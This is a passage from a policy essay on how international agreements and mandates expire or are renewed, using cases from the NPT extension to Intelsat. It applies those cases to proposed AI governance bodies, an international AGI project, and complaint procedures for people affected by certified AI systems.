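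Forethought takes from Posner and Sykes the argument that unanimity protects each member from the others. This argument does not fully apply to renewals, because a high threshold for renewing an expiring mandate protects only the members who want it to end. A small state that relies on inspections of its neighbour's data centres may lose them because the neighbour refuses to renew the mandate.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

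The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a fixed first term because some governments did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently under an untried agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union had proposed unlimited duration, but Italy and West Germany, among others, resisted. Under the compromise in Article X, the parties had to meet 25 years after the treaty entered into force in 1970 and decide, by a majority of all the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Article X included no option to end the treaty and no rule for what would happen if neither kind of extension won a majority.

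When the conference opened in New York in April 1995, the treaty had 178 parties, so a majority of 90 could decide. The nuclear powers and their allies wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia and ten other states proposed rolling 25-year periods, each of which would begin unless a majority decided otherwise. Many states without nuclear weapons worried about leverage, because the nuclear powers had promised in the treaty to pursue disarmament and the renewal was the best chance to press them on it.

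Canada gathered more than a hundred co-sponsors for an indefinite extension, which settled the result. The remaining bargaining was over what the minority would get for accepting it quietly. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, put together a package of disarmament principles, including a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a stronger system of reviews every five years. A separate resolution called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, which Arab governments wanted because Israel had never joined the treaty. On 11 May the conference adopted all of this without a vote. The extension decision recorded that a majority supported indefinite extension, so the dissenters could let it pass without saying they agreed.

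The extension was immediate and permanent, but the promises made in return depended on later cooperation. Governments finished negotiating the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no such zone. States without nuclear weapons can complain at every review conference, but they have no further renewal to withhold. They might have done better to accept one more fixed period and see what the nuclear powers delivered. But a treaty with another end date in 2020 might have encouraged some governments to stay ready to build nuclear weapons in case it lapsed.

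### Coal and steel for fifty years

The European Coal and Steel Community closed on schedule when its founding treaty expired on 23 July 2002. Six countries had signed the treaty in 1951, giving a body called the High Authority power over prices, investment and cartels in the two industries. Article 97 set a term of fifty years and contained no renewal procedure.

When the European Coal and Steel Community's treaty expired after fifty years, very little power went back to the member states. They had merged the Community's High Authority into the European Commission in 1967, and their wider economic treaty of 1957, which has no end date, covered coal and steel as soon as the older treaty lapsed, so both industries remained under European rules. The Community's assets, worth about €1.6 billion, went into a research fund for the two industries.

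Even this orderly ending left a legal gap. In December 2002 the Commission used the old treaty's competition rules to fine a group of Italian steelmakers for running a cartel. An EU court annulled the fines in 2007 because the power to impose them had expired five months before the Commission's decision. In a 2011 case about stainless steel, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could instead use its general competition powers to punish conduct from the treaty's lifetime. An AI treaty with an end date would need a clause on who finishes the cases still open on that date.

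### New START

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, had a much shorter term and no successor treaty ready. Article XIV of the *New START Treaty* set a term of ten years from February 2011 and allowed the two governments to agree to extend it by up to five years. On 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have ended, they extended it by the full five years. Keeping the limits legally binding after 5 February 2026 would therefore have required an amendment or a new treaty.

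Russia suspended its implementation of the treaty in February 2023. In September 2025 it proposed that both sides keep observing the main limits for a year after expiry. This would have been a political promise without the treaty's inspections. The United States did not accept, and the treaty expired on schedule. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the United States did not respond to the offer, but the association's director, Daryl Kimball, writes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Trump turned it down.

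Either government could also have withdrawn from New START, but it would have had to give three months' notice and state which extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Letting the treaty expire required neither. Expiry was also easier to present as a step towards something better, and Trump has said he wants a modernised agreement that includes China. China has little reason to accept, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. Nobody has begun negotiating new limits, so the old ones ended long before any replacement could be ready.

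### Security Council mandates

The Security Council usually gives peacekeeping missions and expert panels a mandate of six or twelve months. Renewal needs nine votes and no veto. A permanent member can therefore end a mission alone by vetoing its renewal, whereas closing it mid-mandate would take nine votes and no veto from another permanent member.

In February 1999, China vetoed the renewal of a small UN force in Macedonia, a few weeks after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan. China said that the country was stable. Fighting broke out there in 2001, though nobody can know whether the force would have prevented it.

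In March 2024 Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the panel of experts that reported on breaches of the UN's sanctions against North Korea. Thirteen members of the Security Council had voted for the extension and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions remain in force because they have no end date. Russia had asked for one and did not get it. A single veto could therefore end the panel, but ending the sanctions would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Eleven governments have since formed their own monitoring team, which publishes reports but has no authority from the Council.

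Some mandates end by agreement. In May 2024 the Council agreed to Iraq's request to close the UN political mission there, set up in 2003. It gave the mission a final 19-month mandate to hand over its work, and the mission closed on 31 December 2025.

### The snapback on Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the Security Council lifted its sanctions in Resolution 2231. Western governments expected Russia or China to veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so the resolution required a vote to keep the sanctions lifted in that case, rather than a vote to reimpose them.

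Any state taking part in the agreement could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force. A permanent member that had made the complaint could veto the new resolution and so restore the sanctions alone. The procedure became known as the snapback, and was itself set to expire on 18 October 2025.

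The United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, two years after it left the agreement. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected that argument, and the Council took no action.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the agreement, gave notice on 28 August 2025. Iran had by then enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limits. The three countries offered to postpone the end date by several months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but they reached no deal. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same count. The sanctions returned on 28 September without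 any country needing to use a veto.

Iran, Russia and China regard the snapback as invalid. They argue that the three European governments had failed to keep their promises of economic relief and had not completed the agreement's procedure for settling disputes. The resolution's wording favours the Europeans on the procedure, because it only encourages participants to use it and lets a state give notice based on what that state believes. The other objection is harder to dismiss, because there is a respectable legal principle that a party cannot claim rights under an agreement it is breaking. The Europeans reply that American sanctions, not their own decisions, destroyed most of the trade they had promised, and that Iran's breaches were much more serious.

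On 18 October 2025 Iran, Russia and China told the UN that Resolution 2231 and all its restrictions had ended that day, as planned. The Europeans and the United States hold that the older sanctions had returned three weeks earlier, with no end date. No court has ruled on the dispute. Russia and China do not accept the sanctions, so Iran can go on trading with both, and the snapback has restored the sanctions more fully in law than in practice.

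### Intelsat's interim agreement

The founders of Intelsat, the satellite organisation with the time-limited blocking rule described earlier, chose a different default. Their first agreement was temporary but would stay in force until they replaced it. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed it in August 1964, after only two years of preparation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that they moved this fast partly because they postponed the hardest questions. The United States had a large technical lead and got control for the first years, while the Europeans, who expected to be stronger later, got a promise to renegotiate.

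The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (British government edition, 1966) required Intelsat's governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the parties hoped to have a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970. If they missed that date, the interim arrangements would continue.

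Governments missed the deadline by three years. The conference opened in February 1969, governments agreed on a text in May 1971, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973. The delay suited the United States, whose negotiators had wanted to keep the interim terms for as long as possible. But they could not stall indefinitely, because any member could leave on three months' notice, and a European departure would probably have wrecked the single worldwide system that the United States wanted.

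The change reduced American power considerably. The United States started with about 61 per cent of the votes. (Forethought gives 60.1 per cent, but that is inconsistent with its other figures.) New members could take up to 17 per cent in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, so the American share could fall no lower than about 50.6 per cent (0.83 × 61). The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) limited any one governor on its board to 40 per cent of the votes. It also required substantive decisions to be supported either by at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or by all but three of the governors, whatever their share.

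| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Definitive agreement, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | About 61 per cent, and always more than half | At most 40 per cent |
| Could the United States pass an ordinary decision alone? | Yes, if enough other members attended | No |
| Could it block a decision alone? | Yes | No, it needed three other governors |
| Who ran the satellites | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat's own management, within six years |

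### Intelsat as a model for an AI project

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a similar structure for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically important mental work. In a 2025 report, it argues that Intelsat shows countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically valuable technology, and that the leading country can gain from sharing control. It acknowledges that AGI would have far more military importance than communications satellites did, and that the United States now depends on allies for parts of the supply chain, such as Dutch chip-making machines, whereas it could have built the satellites without them.

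Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress, contains a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States and eight allies. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, most decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones would need two-thirds. Members would promise not to train models above a certain size without the project's approval. Like the 1964 agreement, the treaty would be interim, and members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

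The draft does not specify what happens if the members miss that deadline. If the interim terms continued, as they did at Intelsat, the United States could keep its majority by refusing every alternative, because amending the treaty is a major decision and 52 per cent of the votes is enough to block it. If the treaty lapsed, the limits on training outside the project would end too, probably at a time when many more developers could exceed them. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States. The proposal includes remote kill switches for all the founders and encrypted models that no founder could unlock alone, which would make a takeover harder but would not produce a new agreement.

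Choosing the date would also be harder. Intelsat's members could see when their satellites covered the world, while members of an AGI project might argue for years about whether they had built AGI. The draft lets an expert committee settle the question if necessary, and whoever appoints that committee would have some control over when renegotiation began.

A bigger difference is that in 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so waiting helped the Europeans. An AI lead might grow instead, particularly if advanced systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. The allies would have the most bargaining power at the start, while the United States still needed their machines and chips, so a promise of better terms later would be worth less to them than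 it was to the Europeans. They should at least insist on writing the default into the first treaty, for example by requiring the American share to fall to 40 per cent on the deadline unless the members agree otherwise.

### Does expiry protect members from entrenched bodies?

The case for sunset clauses is that institutions outlive their usefulness. Staff want to keep their jobs, host cities want the conferences, and no government cares enough about one minor body to campaign to close it. With an end date, the body closes unless its supporters persuade governments again that it is needed.

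International bodies whose mandates expire nearly always seem to win renewal. The Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy, began in 2006 with a five-year mandate. The General Assembly renewed it for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, and made it permanent in December 2025. The UN's refugee agency started work in 1951 with a three-year mandate. The Assembly kept renewing it, usually for five years at a time, until it removed the time limit in 2003.

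A body can survive past its original term without having become entrenched. The refugee agency lasted because there were still refugees. The Forum cannot make binding decisions, so a government that finds it useless loses little by letting it continue. The approach of its first renewal also usefully drew attention to complaints that its discussions led nowhere, and a UN working group later recommended improvements. Now that the Forum is permanent, its critics will have to draw attention to its failings without the help of a renewal date.

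How much an expiring mandate protects a member depends on the renewal rule. If a simple majority can renew the mandate, the end date gives an outvoted member little more than another chance to speak. If renewal needs consensus, any member can end a body it has come to oppose by blocking renewal, but every other member can then lose a body it relies on. Any threshold that lets a dissenter end a mandate also lets a state do so to escape inspection.

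A member that can block a mandate's renewal can also demand concessions in return for its consent. In 2014 the Security Council allowed UN convoys to carry aid into Syria through four border crossings without the Syrian government's permission. Russia, the government's ally, used the renewals to reduce the crossings to two in January 2020 and one that July. In July 2023 it vetoed a nine-month renewal that thirteen members supported, and the mandate lapsed. Syria then offered to let the UN use the last crossing on Syrian terms. Over three years, Russia had narrowed and then ended the mandate without needing a majority, while aid agencies rarely knew whether they could deliver food six months later.

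Deadlines also affect what states do beforehand. Finke, who recommends a five-year term for an agreement to limit AI, concedes that developers who expect a limit to lapse can use the remaining time to prepare, and that everyone with an interest in the outcome will lobby around the same date. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, is a possible precedent. Any of its five parties could end it at the close of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice. Japan's navy began designing the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size, in 1934. Japan gave notice that December, and shipbuilders laid the Yamato's keel in November 1937. A company that knew when a limit on AI training would end could likewise order chips and build a data centre in advance, then start training the day the limit lapsed.

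Some of these problems arise because the body's future depends on a single vote. Suppose the ten-state inspectorate needs seven votes to continue for another five years, but six members can extend it for a single extra year. If only six support it, the other four cannot close it immediately, and the six have a year to win a seventh vote by changing whatever another member dislikes. If they fail, the mandate ends. The four can still get out, but they have to wait a year, which gives the states that relied on the inspectors time to arrange something else.

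## Weaker states and populations without a seat

A veto helps a small state as much as a large one if the rules grant it, but a threat to leave helps only a state that the other members would miss. The United States won better postal rates by giving notice in 2018 that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, but Barbados could not have done the same. If a country with no chip industry and no frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable models) left the sixty-state computing treaty, the other members would lose one contribution and one vote, and the number of large training runs in the world would not change.

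### Why weak states join bodies they dislike

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that a state's free decision to join a body does not show that it expected to end up better off than before. He reasoned that powerful states can go ahead without the others, which removes the option of keeping things as they were. A weaker state then has to compare joining with being left out.

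One of Gruber's examples is Mexico. After a free trade agreement between the United States and Canada took effect in 1989, Mexico risked losing exports and investment to Canada, so in 1990 it asked for an agreement of its own. Gruber argues that Mexican leaders would have preferred no North American agreement at all. The example is open to dispute, because President Carlos Salinas also wanted a treaty that would protect his economic reforms from his successors.

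Suppose a government values its position at 10 before any AI body exists. The main chip-producing states then set one up and sell advanced chips and models only to members. The government's position is now worth 4 outside the body and 6 inside it, under rules it did not write, so it joins. Its consent is legally valid, but it is worse off than before, and its right to withdraw is of little use because leaving would take it to 4, not back to 10.

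Some governments are already considering conditions of this kind. AllAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France said in November 2026 that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration by leaders and AI executives, to get access to markets. That condition would mainly affect sellers. An August report is closer to Gruber's case. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, reports that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps.

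Gruber's argument holds only if the powerful states control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Dhanani (2026) finds in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that countries in the global South are gaining choices as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer. Rivalry among suppliers therefore protects small states, at least for now. A treaty that united all the main suppliers would end that protection, but it could also do the most to limit dangerous AI.

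Weaker states have looked for their own leverage. At the UN in September 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI infrastructure to its cobalt, and South Africa cited Africa's minerals in claiming a role in rule-making (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). But cobalt goes mostly into batteries, so an embargo would probably hurt carmakers sooner than AI companies. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to have a "kill switch" that cuts off a foreign model in an emergency, and told a summit in Bridgetown that this "has to be a condition of the sale". The switch would let Barbados stop using a model without anyone's permission, but a bank that depends on the model would stop working too. Participants at the same summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to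 manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). These would strengthen a small state's bargaining position more than a kill switch would, because the state would have an alternative if it cut off a foreign model.

### Absence from AI forums

The best-known figure on exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of an advisory body appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the global South, were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, but only G7 members could have been, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers. The count also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI, in which poorer countries did take part.

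Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 count with the same seven initiatives. The UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 widened attendance. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts it at nearly 170 states, while Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) says all 193 took part, which may be the number entitled to attend. Guterres said in November that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That cannot be literally true, because the General Assembly has passed resolutions on AI, and he may have meant forums like those in the 2024 count. If so, most of the 118 countries outside all seven initiatives have now been to at least one international meeting on AI governance. Counting WAICO would further reduce the number of countries left out, since signatories such as Sudan, Togo and Zambia appear to have joined none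 of the seven.

Influence is harder to measure than attendance, but the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, judged in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that over 100 countries had no meaningful voice in AI governance. Funding may be one reason, as Zambia's complaint about funding for the next Dialogue suggests.

At Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). An appeal launched by Norway and Finland in September was mainly about control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks for mandatory testing before release and for UN members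 to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. It also calls for every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but does not mention votes.

Counts of the September signatories differ because the list stayed open. The Finnish version names leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later the Dutch government's list had 21 countries, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) put the count at 26 by 25 September. The Finnish list includes only two African countries, Kenya and South Africa, and none from Latin America or the Caribbean. An institution designed by these signatories could be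 strong and still exclude most of the 118 from the negotiations over its rules.

States would still disagree if more of them had seats. Mottley told the General Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Pakistan takes the calls to slow frontier AI seriously but has warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice president said his country refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia".

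### Those affected and those bound

Guterres's claim about exposed countries is close to what philosophers call the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Its main rival is the all-subjected principle, that everyone bound by a decision should have a say in it.

The two principles can give opposite answers. The hospital that ran its software from the closed data centre is affected, but the closure order does not bind it. A limit on training binds a member state with no large data centres, though it may barely affect that state.

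The philosopher Robert Goodin made the most discussed argument for the all-affected principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007).

1. Before a group can vote, somebody must decide who belongs to it.
2. The group cannot settle this by voting, because it would already need a list of voters.
3. Territory, nationality and shared history are the usual criteria. They are plausible mainly because people who live together affect one another's interests, so the better criterion is affected interests themselves.
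4. Who is affected depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. To avoid going in a circle, the group must include everyone whom any of the options could affect.
5. The group also controls its own agenda, so the options include everything it might decide to consider.
6. Almost any group could make some decision that would affect almost anyone. Almost everyone should therefore have a vote on almost everything.

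Goodin accepts as an ideal the conclusion that a worldwide electorate should make every decision, though many readers take it as proof that a premise is false. Because such an electorate is impractical, he suggests limiting what groups may do to outsiders, or making groups compensate them.

Robert Nozick gave a counterexample to the third premise in 1974. If four men propose marriage to one woman, her choice may affect all of them deeply, yet none of them should get a vote on it. Being affected by a decision is therefore not enough to earn a vote when the decision belongs to someone else by right. A defender can answer that the principle applies to public power, not private choices. That seems right, and an AI inspectorate exercises public power.

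The fifth premise looks weaker when the group is an international body. A parliament can take up almost any subject, but a treaty can confine a body to certifying medical software, and such a body could not affect everyone. The narrower the mandate, the fewer people have a claim. A body that controls dangerous AI training is the exception, because even with a narrow mandate, it could set the limit too high and allow a disaster that reaches people in every country. Goodin's conclusion is less absurd for that body than for almost any other group.

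Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. A patient would then have more say than a distant bystander, but someone has to measure the stakes, and whoever does will largely determine the result. A right to a hearing and a reasoned answer is much easier to extend to outsiders than a vote.

The all-subjected principle gives a shorter list of people to consult, since one can usually look up whom a rule binds. But a body could escape any duty to consult people by harming only those it has no authority over. Goodin argued in 2016 that the principle still includes a great many foreigners, because states claim legal power over so much conduct abroad. The Kenyan developer who must follow the EU's AI Act to sell in Europe is one of them.

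### States that never joined

International law protects outsiders more narrowly. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party unless that state consents. The state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, applied the same idea to the Treaty of Versailles. France argued that the treaty had abolished the customs-free zones on its border with Switzerland. The court held that the treaty did not bind Switzerland, which had never joined it, except to the extent that Switzerland had accepted its terms.

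A treaty creates no legal duties for states that don't join it, but it can still affect them. MARPOL's port rules and the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, for example, made it harder for states to stay out. An AI treaty could do the same to a country that imports all its chips. A non-party can also become bound by a treaty rule if the rule becomes customary law and the state does not object in time.

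The rule also does not help a population whose government has joined, because the government's consent counts as the consent of the whole country, including people who opposed it and people who could not vote. These people need a procedure that does not go through their government, and international bodies have tried several.

### The Narmada dams and the World Bank Inspection Panel

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar project, a dam and canal system on the Narmada river. The reservoir alone would displace at least 100,000 people. Villagers and campaigners, most famously Medha Patkar, marched, went on hunger strike and lobbied legislators in the countries that funded the Bank. The Bank commissioned an independent review, which found in 1992 that the Bank had broken its own policies on resettlement and the environment, and recommended that it step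 back from the project.

The Bank's board voted to continue the loan on stricter conditions. In March 1993, as the deadline for meeting them approached, India gave up the rest of the loan and kept building with its own money. By driving out the Bank, the protesters had lost the one international institution whose rules protected them. India's Supreme Court let construction continue in 2000.

The board created the Inspection Panel in September 1993, largely because of Narmada. Two or more people who live in a project's area can file a request if they believe the Bank has harmed them, or is likely to, by failing to follow its own policies. They must first raise the problem with the Bank's staff, but they do not need their government's agreement.

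The Bank's management then has 21 working days to respond, and the three-member Panel takes about another 21 to check that the request is eligible. If the Panel recommends an investigation, the board normally approves it without debating the merits. Since a reform in 2020, the complainants and the borrower can try mediation before the investigation begins. After the investigation, management proposes remedies, and the board, which represents the Bank's member governments, decides what to do. The Panel cannot stop a project or award compensation.

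By the early 2020s, people had filed more than 150 requests, and the Panel had carried out full investigations in roughly a quarter of them. Some requests had large effects. The first, in 1994, was about the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank dropped the project the following year. In 2000 the Panel found serious breaches in a plan to resettle some 58,000 poor farmers in a traditionally Tibetan and Mongolian area of western China. China withdrew its request for Bank funding and said it would go ahead by itself. Such complaints are strongest when the borrower cannot pay for the project any other way.

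### Kadi and the sanctions Ombudsperson

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaida, which required every UN member to freeze his assets. The committee gave him no evidence and no hearing. To get off the list, he needed a government to take up his case and every member of the committee to agree.

Kadi sued in the European Union, which had frozen his money under its own regulation. The European Court of Justice ruled for him on 3 September 2008. It held that the regulation violated his rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property, but it did not claim any power to review the Security Council. The judges gave the EU three months to fix the defects. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept the freeze in place. He sued again and won in 2010, then won the final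 appeal in 2013.

After these rulings, the Security Council still required EU members to freeze assets, but their own court might forbid it. In December 2009 the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from this list, and in June 2011 it gave her recommendations real force.

Anyone on the list can apply, without help from a government. The Ombudsperson gathers information for four to six months, discusses the case with the applicant for another two to four, and reports to the committee. If she recommends keeping the name, it stays. If she recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it or one of them takes the matter to the Council. This resembles the WTO's reverse consensus, except that here the rule protects the individual.

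Roughly two out of three completed applications have ended in removal from the list, and the committee does not appear to have overruled any of the Ombudsperson's recommendations. Kadi came off the list in October 2012, almost eleven years after he was put on it, once the Ombudsperson had reviewed his case. But the office covers only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, and people on the UN's other sanctions lists have a weaker procedure. The post was also empty for about a year from August 2017, and a later holder resigned over what he saw as its lack of independence.

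Pressure from the European court probably did as much to give the Ombudsperson its powers as any concern for fairness in the Council. The court could not cancel the listing, but it could make the listing unenforceable in one of the world's largest economies. People without the support of a comparable court have found it harder to get such an office.

### Petitions to the Trusteeship Council

The UN Trusteeship Council had the most open procedure. After 1945 it supervised eleven territories, most of them former German colonies or Japanese possessions, that other countries ran on the UN's behalf. Both inhabitants and outsiders could petition the Council in writing or in person. The Council examined petitions together with the administering power's comments, sent missions to the territories, and passed resolutions by majority vote, but it could only make recommendations. Administering powers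 held half the seats, and a tied vote failed.

In the 1950s, people in French Cameroon alone sent tens of thousands of petitions to the UN Trusteeship Council. In 1947 Sylvanus Olympio came to New York to ask the Council to reunite the Ewe people, who lived on both sides of the border between British and French Togoland. He became an international figure and later the first president of independent Togo, but the Ewe are still divided because British Togoland voted in 1956 to join what became Ghana.

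A petition from the Marshall Islands is a closer parallel to the problems of AI. The United States administered the islands and tested nuclear weapons there. On 1 March 1954, a test was far more powerful than its designers had predicted, and fallout reached inhabited atolls. That April, Marshallese leaders asked the UN to stop the tests or, failing that, to have the United States take better precautions. Proposals to stop the tests failed in the Trusteeship Council, where the majority recommended precautions and compensation. The United States continued testing in the islands until 1958.

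The petition gave the Marshallese a public record and may have helped them get compensation later. But the state that endangered them also represented them, and its allies had enough votes to protect it. The Council suspended its work in 1994, after Palau, the last trust territory, became independent.

### Free, prior and informed consent

All these procedures start after a body has acted, whereas free, prior and informed consent requires the people affected to agree beforehand. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 144 votes to four, applies this principle to Indigenous peoples. Under the declaration, governments must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through institutions those peoples have chosen, to obtain their consent to laws and projects that may affect them. Governments may not relocate them from their land unless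 they consent.

The state or the company starts the consultation, so a community does not have to file anything. The main dispute is over what happens if the community refuses. The declaration is not binding, and many governments accept a duty to seek consent but deny that this gives communities a veto. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further, ruling in a case brought by the Saramaka people of Suriname that large projects with a major impact on their territory required their consent. The judgment bound Suriname, which has been slow to carry it out.

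There is no good worldwide count of how often a refusal stops a project. One refusal stopped a bauxite mine in the Niyamgiri hills of eastern India, under a domestic law on forest rights. In 2013 India's Supreme Court let village assemblies consider whether the mine would violate their religious and other rights. All twelve rejected it, and the environment ministry refused permission in January 2014. The villagers succeeded because a court made the government ask them and the ministry then accepted their answer. Elsewhere, consultations have often taken place after the contracts were signed, or with leaders the company had picked.

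### Which procedures could an AI body use?

| Procedure | Who starts it | Who has the last word | Where it would fit in AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection Panel | Two or more people whom a project harms or may harm | The Bank's board | A certifier or fund with detailed rules of its own |
| Ombudsperson | Anyone on the sanctions list | The committee by consensus, or the Security Council | Orders that name a person, company or data centre |
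| Trusteeship petitions | Anyone | A council in which administering powers held half the seats | Forums that can only recommend, such as the UN Dialogue |
| Indigenous consent | The state or company, before it acts | Usually the government or a court | A data centre on Indigenous land, or a model built from a community's recordings |

Suppose the sixty-state body also certifies medical AI and approves a system that decides which patients in public clinics need urgent care. Its standard allows such a system to miss at most 3 per cent of emergencies. In one member state, 95 per cent of emergency patients speak the majority language, and the system misses 2 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent speak a creole, and the system misses 9 per cent of them. The overall rate is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 9 = 2.35 per cent, so the system passes. If 200,000 people a year arrive with an emergency, 10,000 of them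 speak the creole, and the system misses 900 of these patients, compared with 200 at the majority's rate.

The languages are invented, but the gap is realistic. allAfrica reports that a November 2026 brief by the UN's Scientific Panel found that AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages from Africa to the Caribbean. The health ministry supports the certificate because the system has shortened queues for almost everyone, so it will not complain on behalf of the creole speakers, opt out of the standard or threaten to leave. Another member could raise the matter but has little reason to annoy the ministry.

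A panel like the World Bank's would let two patients file a complaint without the ministry's approval. The complaint would probably fail, because the certifier followed its own rules, which did not require results by language. The panel's designers would have to give it a rule to enforce, such as one requiring a system to meet the standard for every sizeable language group in the country where clinics use it, or let it examine whether the certifier's rules are adequate. Governments are likely to resist the second option.

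An Ombudsperson would be of little direct use to the patients, because no decision names them. It would better suit a developer refused a certificate or a data centre owner facing a closure order. But the patients' panel could use the Ombudsperson's decision rule, under which a finding takes effect after 60 days unless every member of the governing council agrees to reject it. The ministry would then need the support of every council member to defeat a finding. The rule would also make a mistaken finding hard to correct, so it would be sensible to limit the automatic effect to suspending the certificate for creole speakers until the developer fixes the fault.

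The patients could also go to court, as Kadi did. A national court might order the clinics to stop using the system for creole speakers, even though it could not cancel the certificate in the other fifty-nine states. Suing the certifier would be much harder, because international organisations usually have immunity. When Indian fishing communities sued the World Bank's private lending arm over a coal plant, the US Supreme Court held in 2019 that the lender's immunity was not absolute. Lower courts dismissed the case anyway, because the conduct at issue had too little to do with the United States.

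A petition procedure would be very easy to add, and the creole speakers could use it to put their figures on record. But with the ministry's allies in the majority, they could expect about the same result as the Marshallese got. A consent requirement would have brought the problem to light earlier, but it is unclear who could consent for everyone who speaks a language. Consent requirements work better where a people has its own institutions and something specific to refuse, such as a company's request to train a speech model on recordings of the people's elders.

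If a foreign panel could withdraw the system from everyone, 5 per cent of patients might seem to be overruling the other 95 per cent. That would be a serious objection, since most of the country benefits from the system and the ministry may answer to an elected government. The objection is much weaker against a partial suspension, which leaves the majority's shorter queues almost unchanged. Elections are also a poor remedy for a group this small, particularly if nobody publishes the error rate by language.

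The ministry could still end the case. If no domestic law required a certificate, it could keep using the system without one, or take the country out of the treaty, much as India gave up the rest of the Narmada loan. A survival clause could let the panel finish complaints filed before the exit and publish its findings, but it could not make the clinics act on them.

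## Leaving an agreement that limits dangerous AI

A state that left an agreement limiting AI training could endanger people in every country, whereas if the health ministry took its country out of the treaty, its own patients would suffer most. Negotiators of an AI training agreement would have to decide whether members may leave at all, and what a departing state may keep.

### The case for a conditional exit

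Most people who draft these agreements allow withdrawal, and some attach heavy conditions to it. The reasoning for conditions has three steps:

1. States will not accept limits on AI that they can never leave.
2. One state that leaves could create a danger to all the others.
3. The agreement should therefore keep a right to leave but make its use safe.

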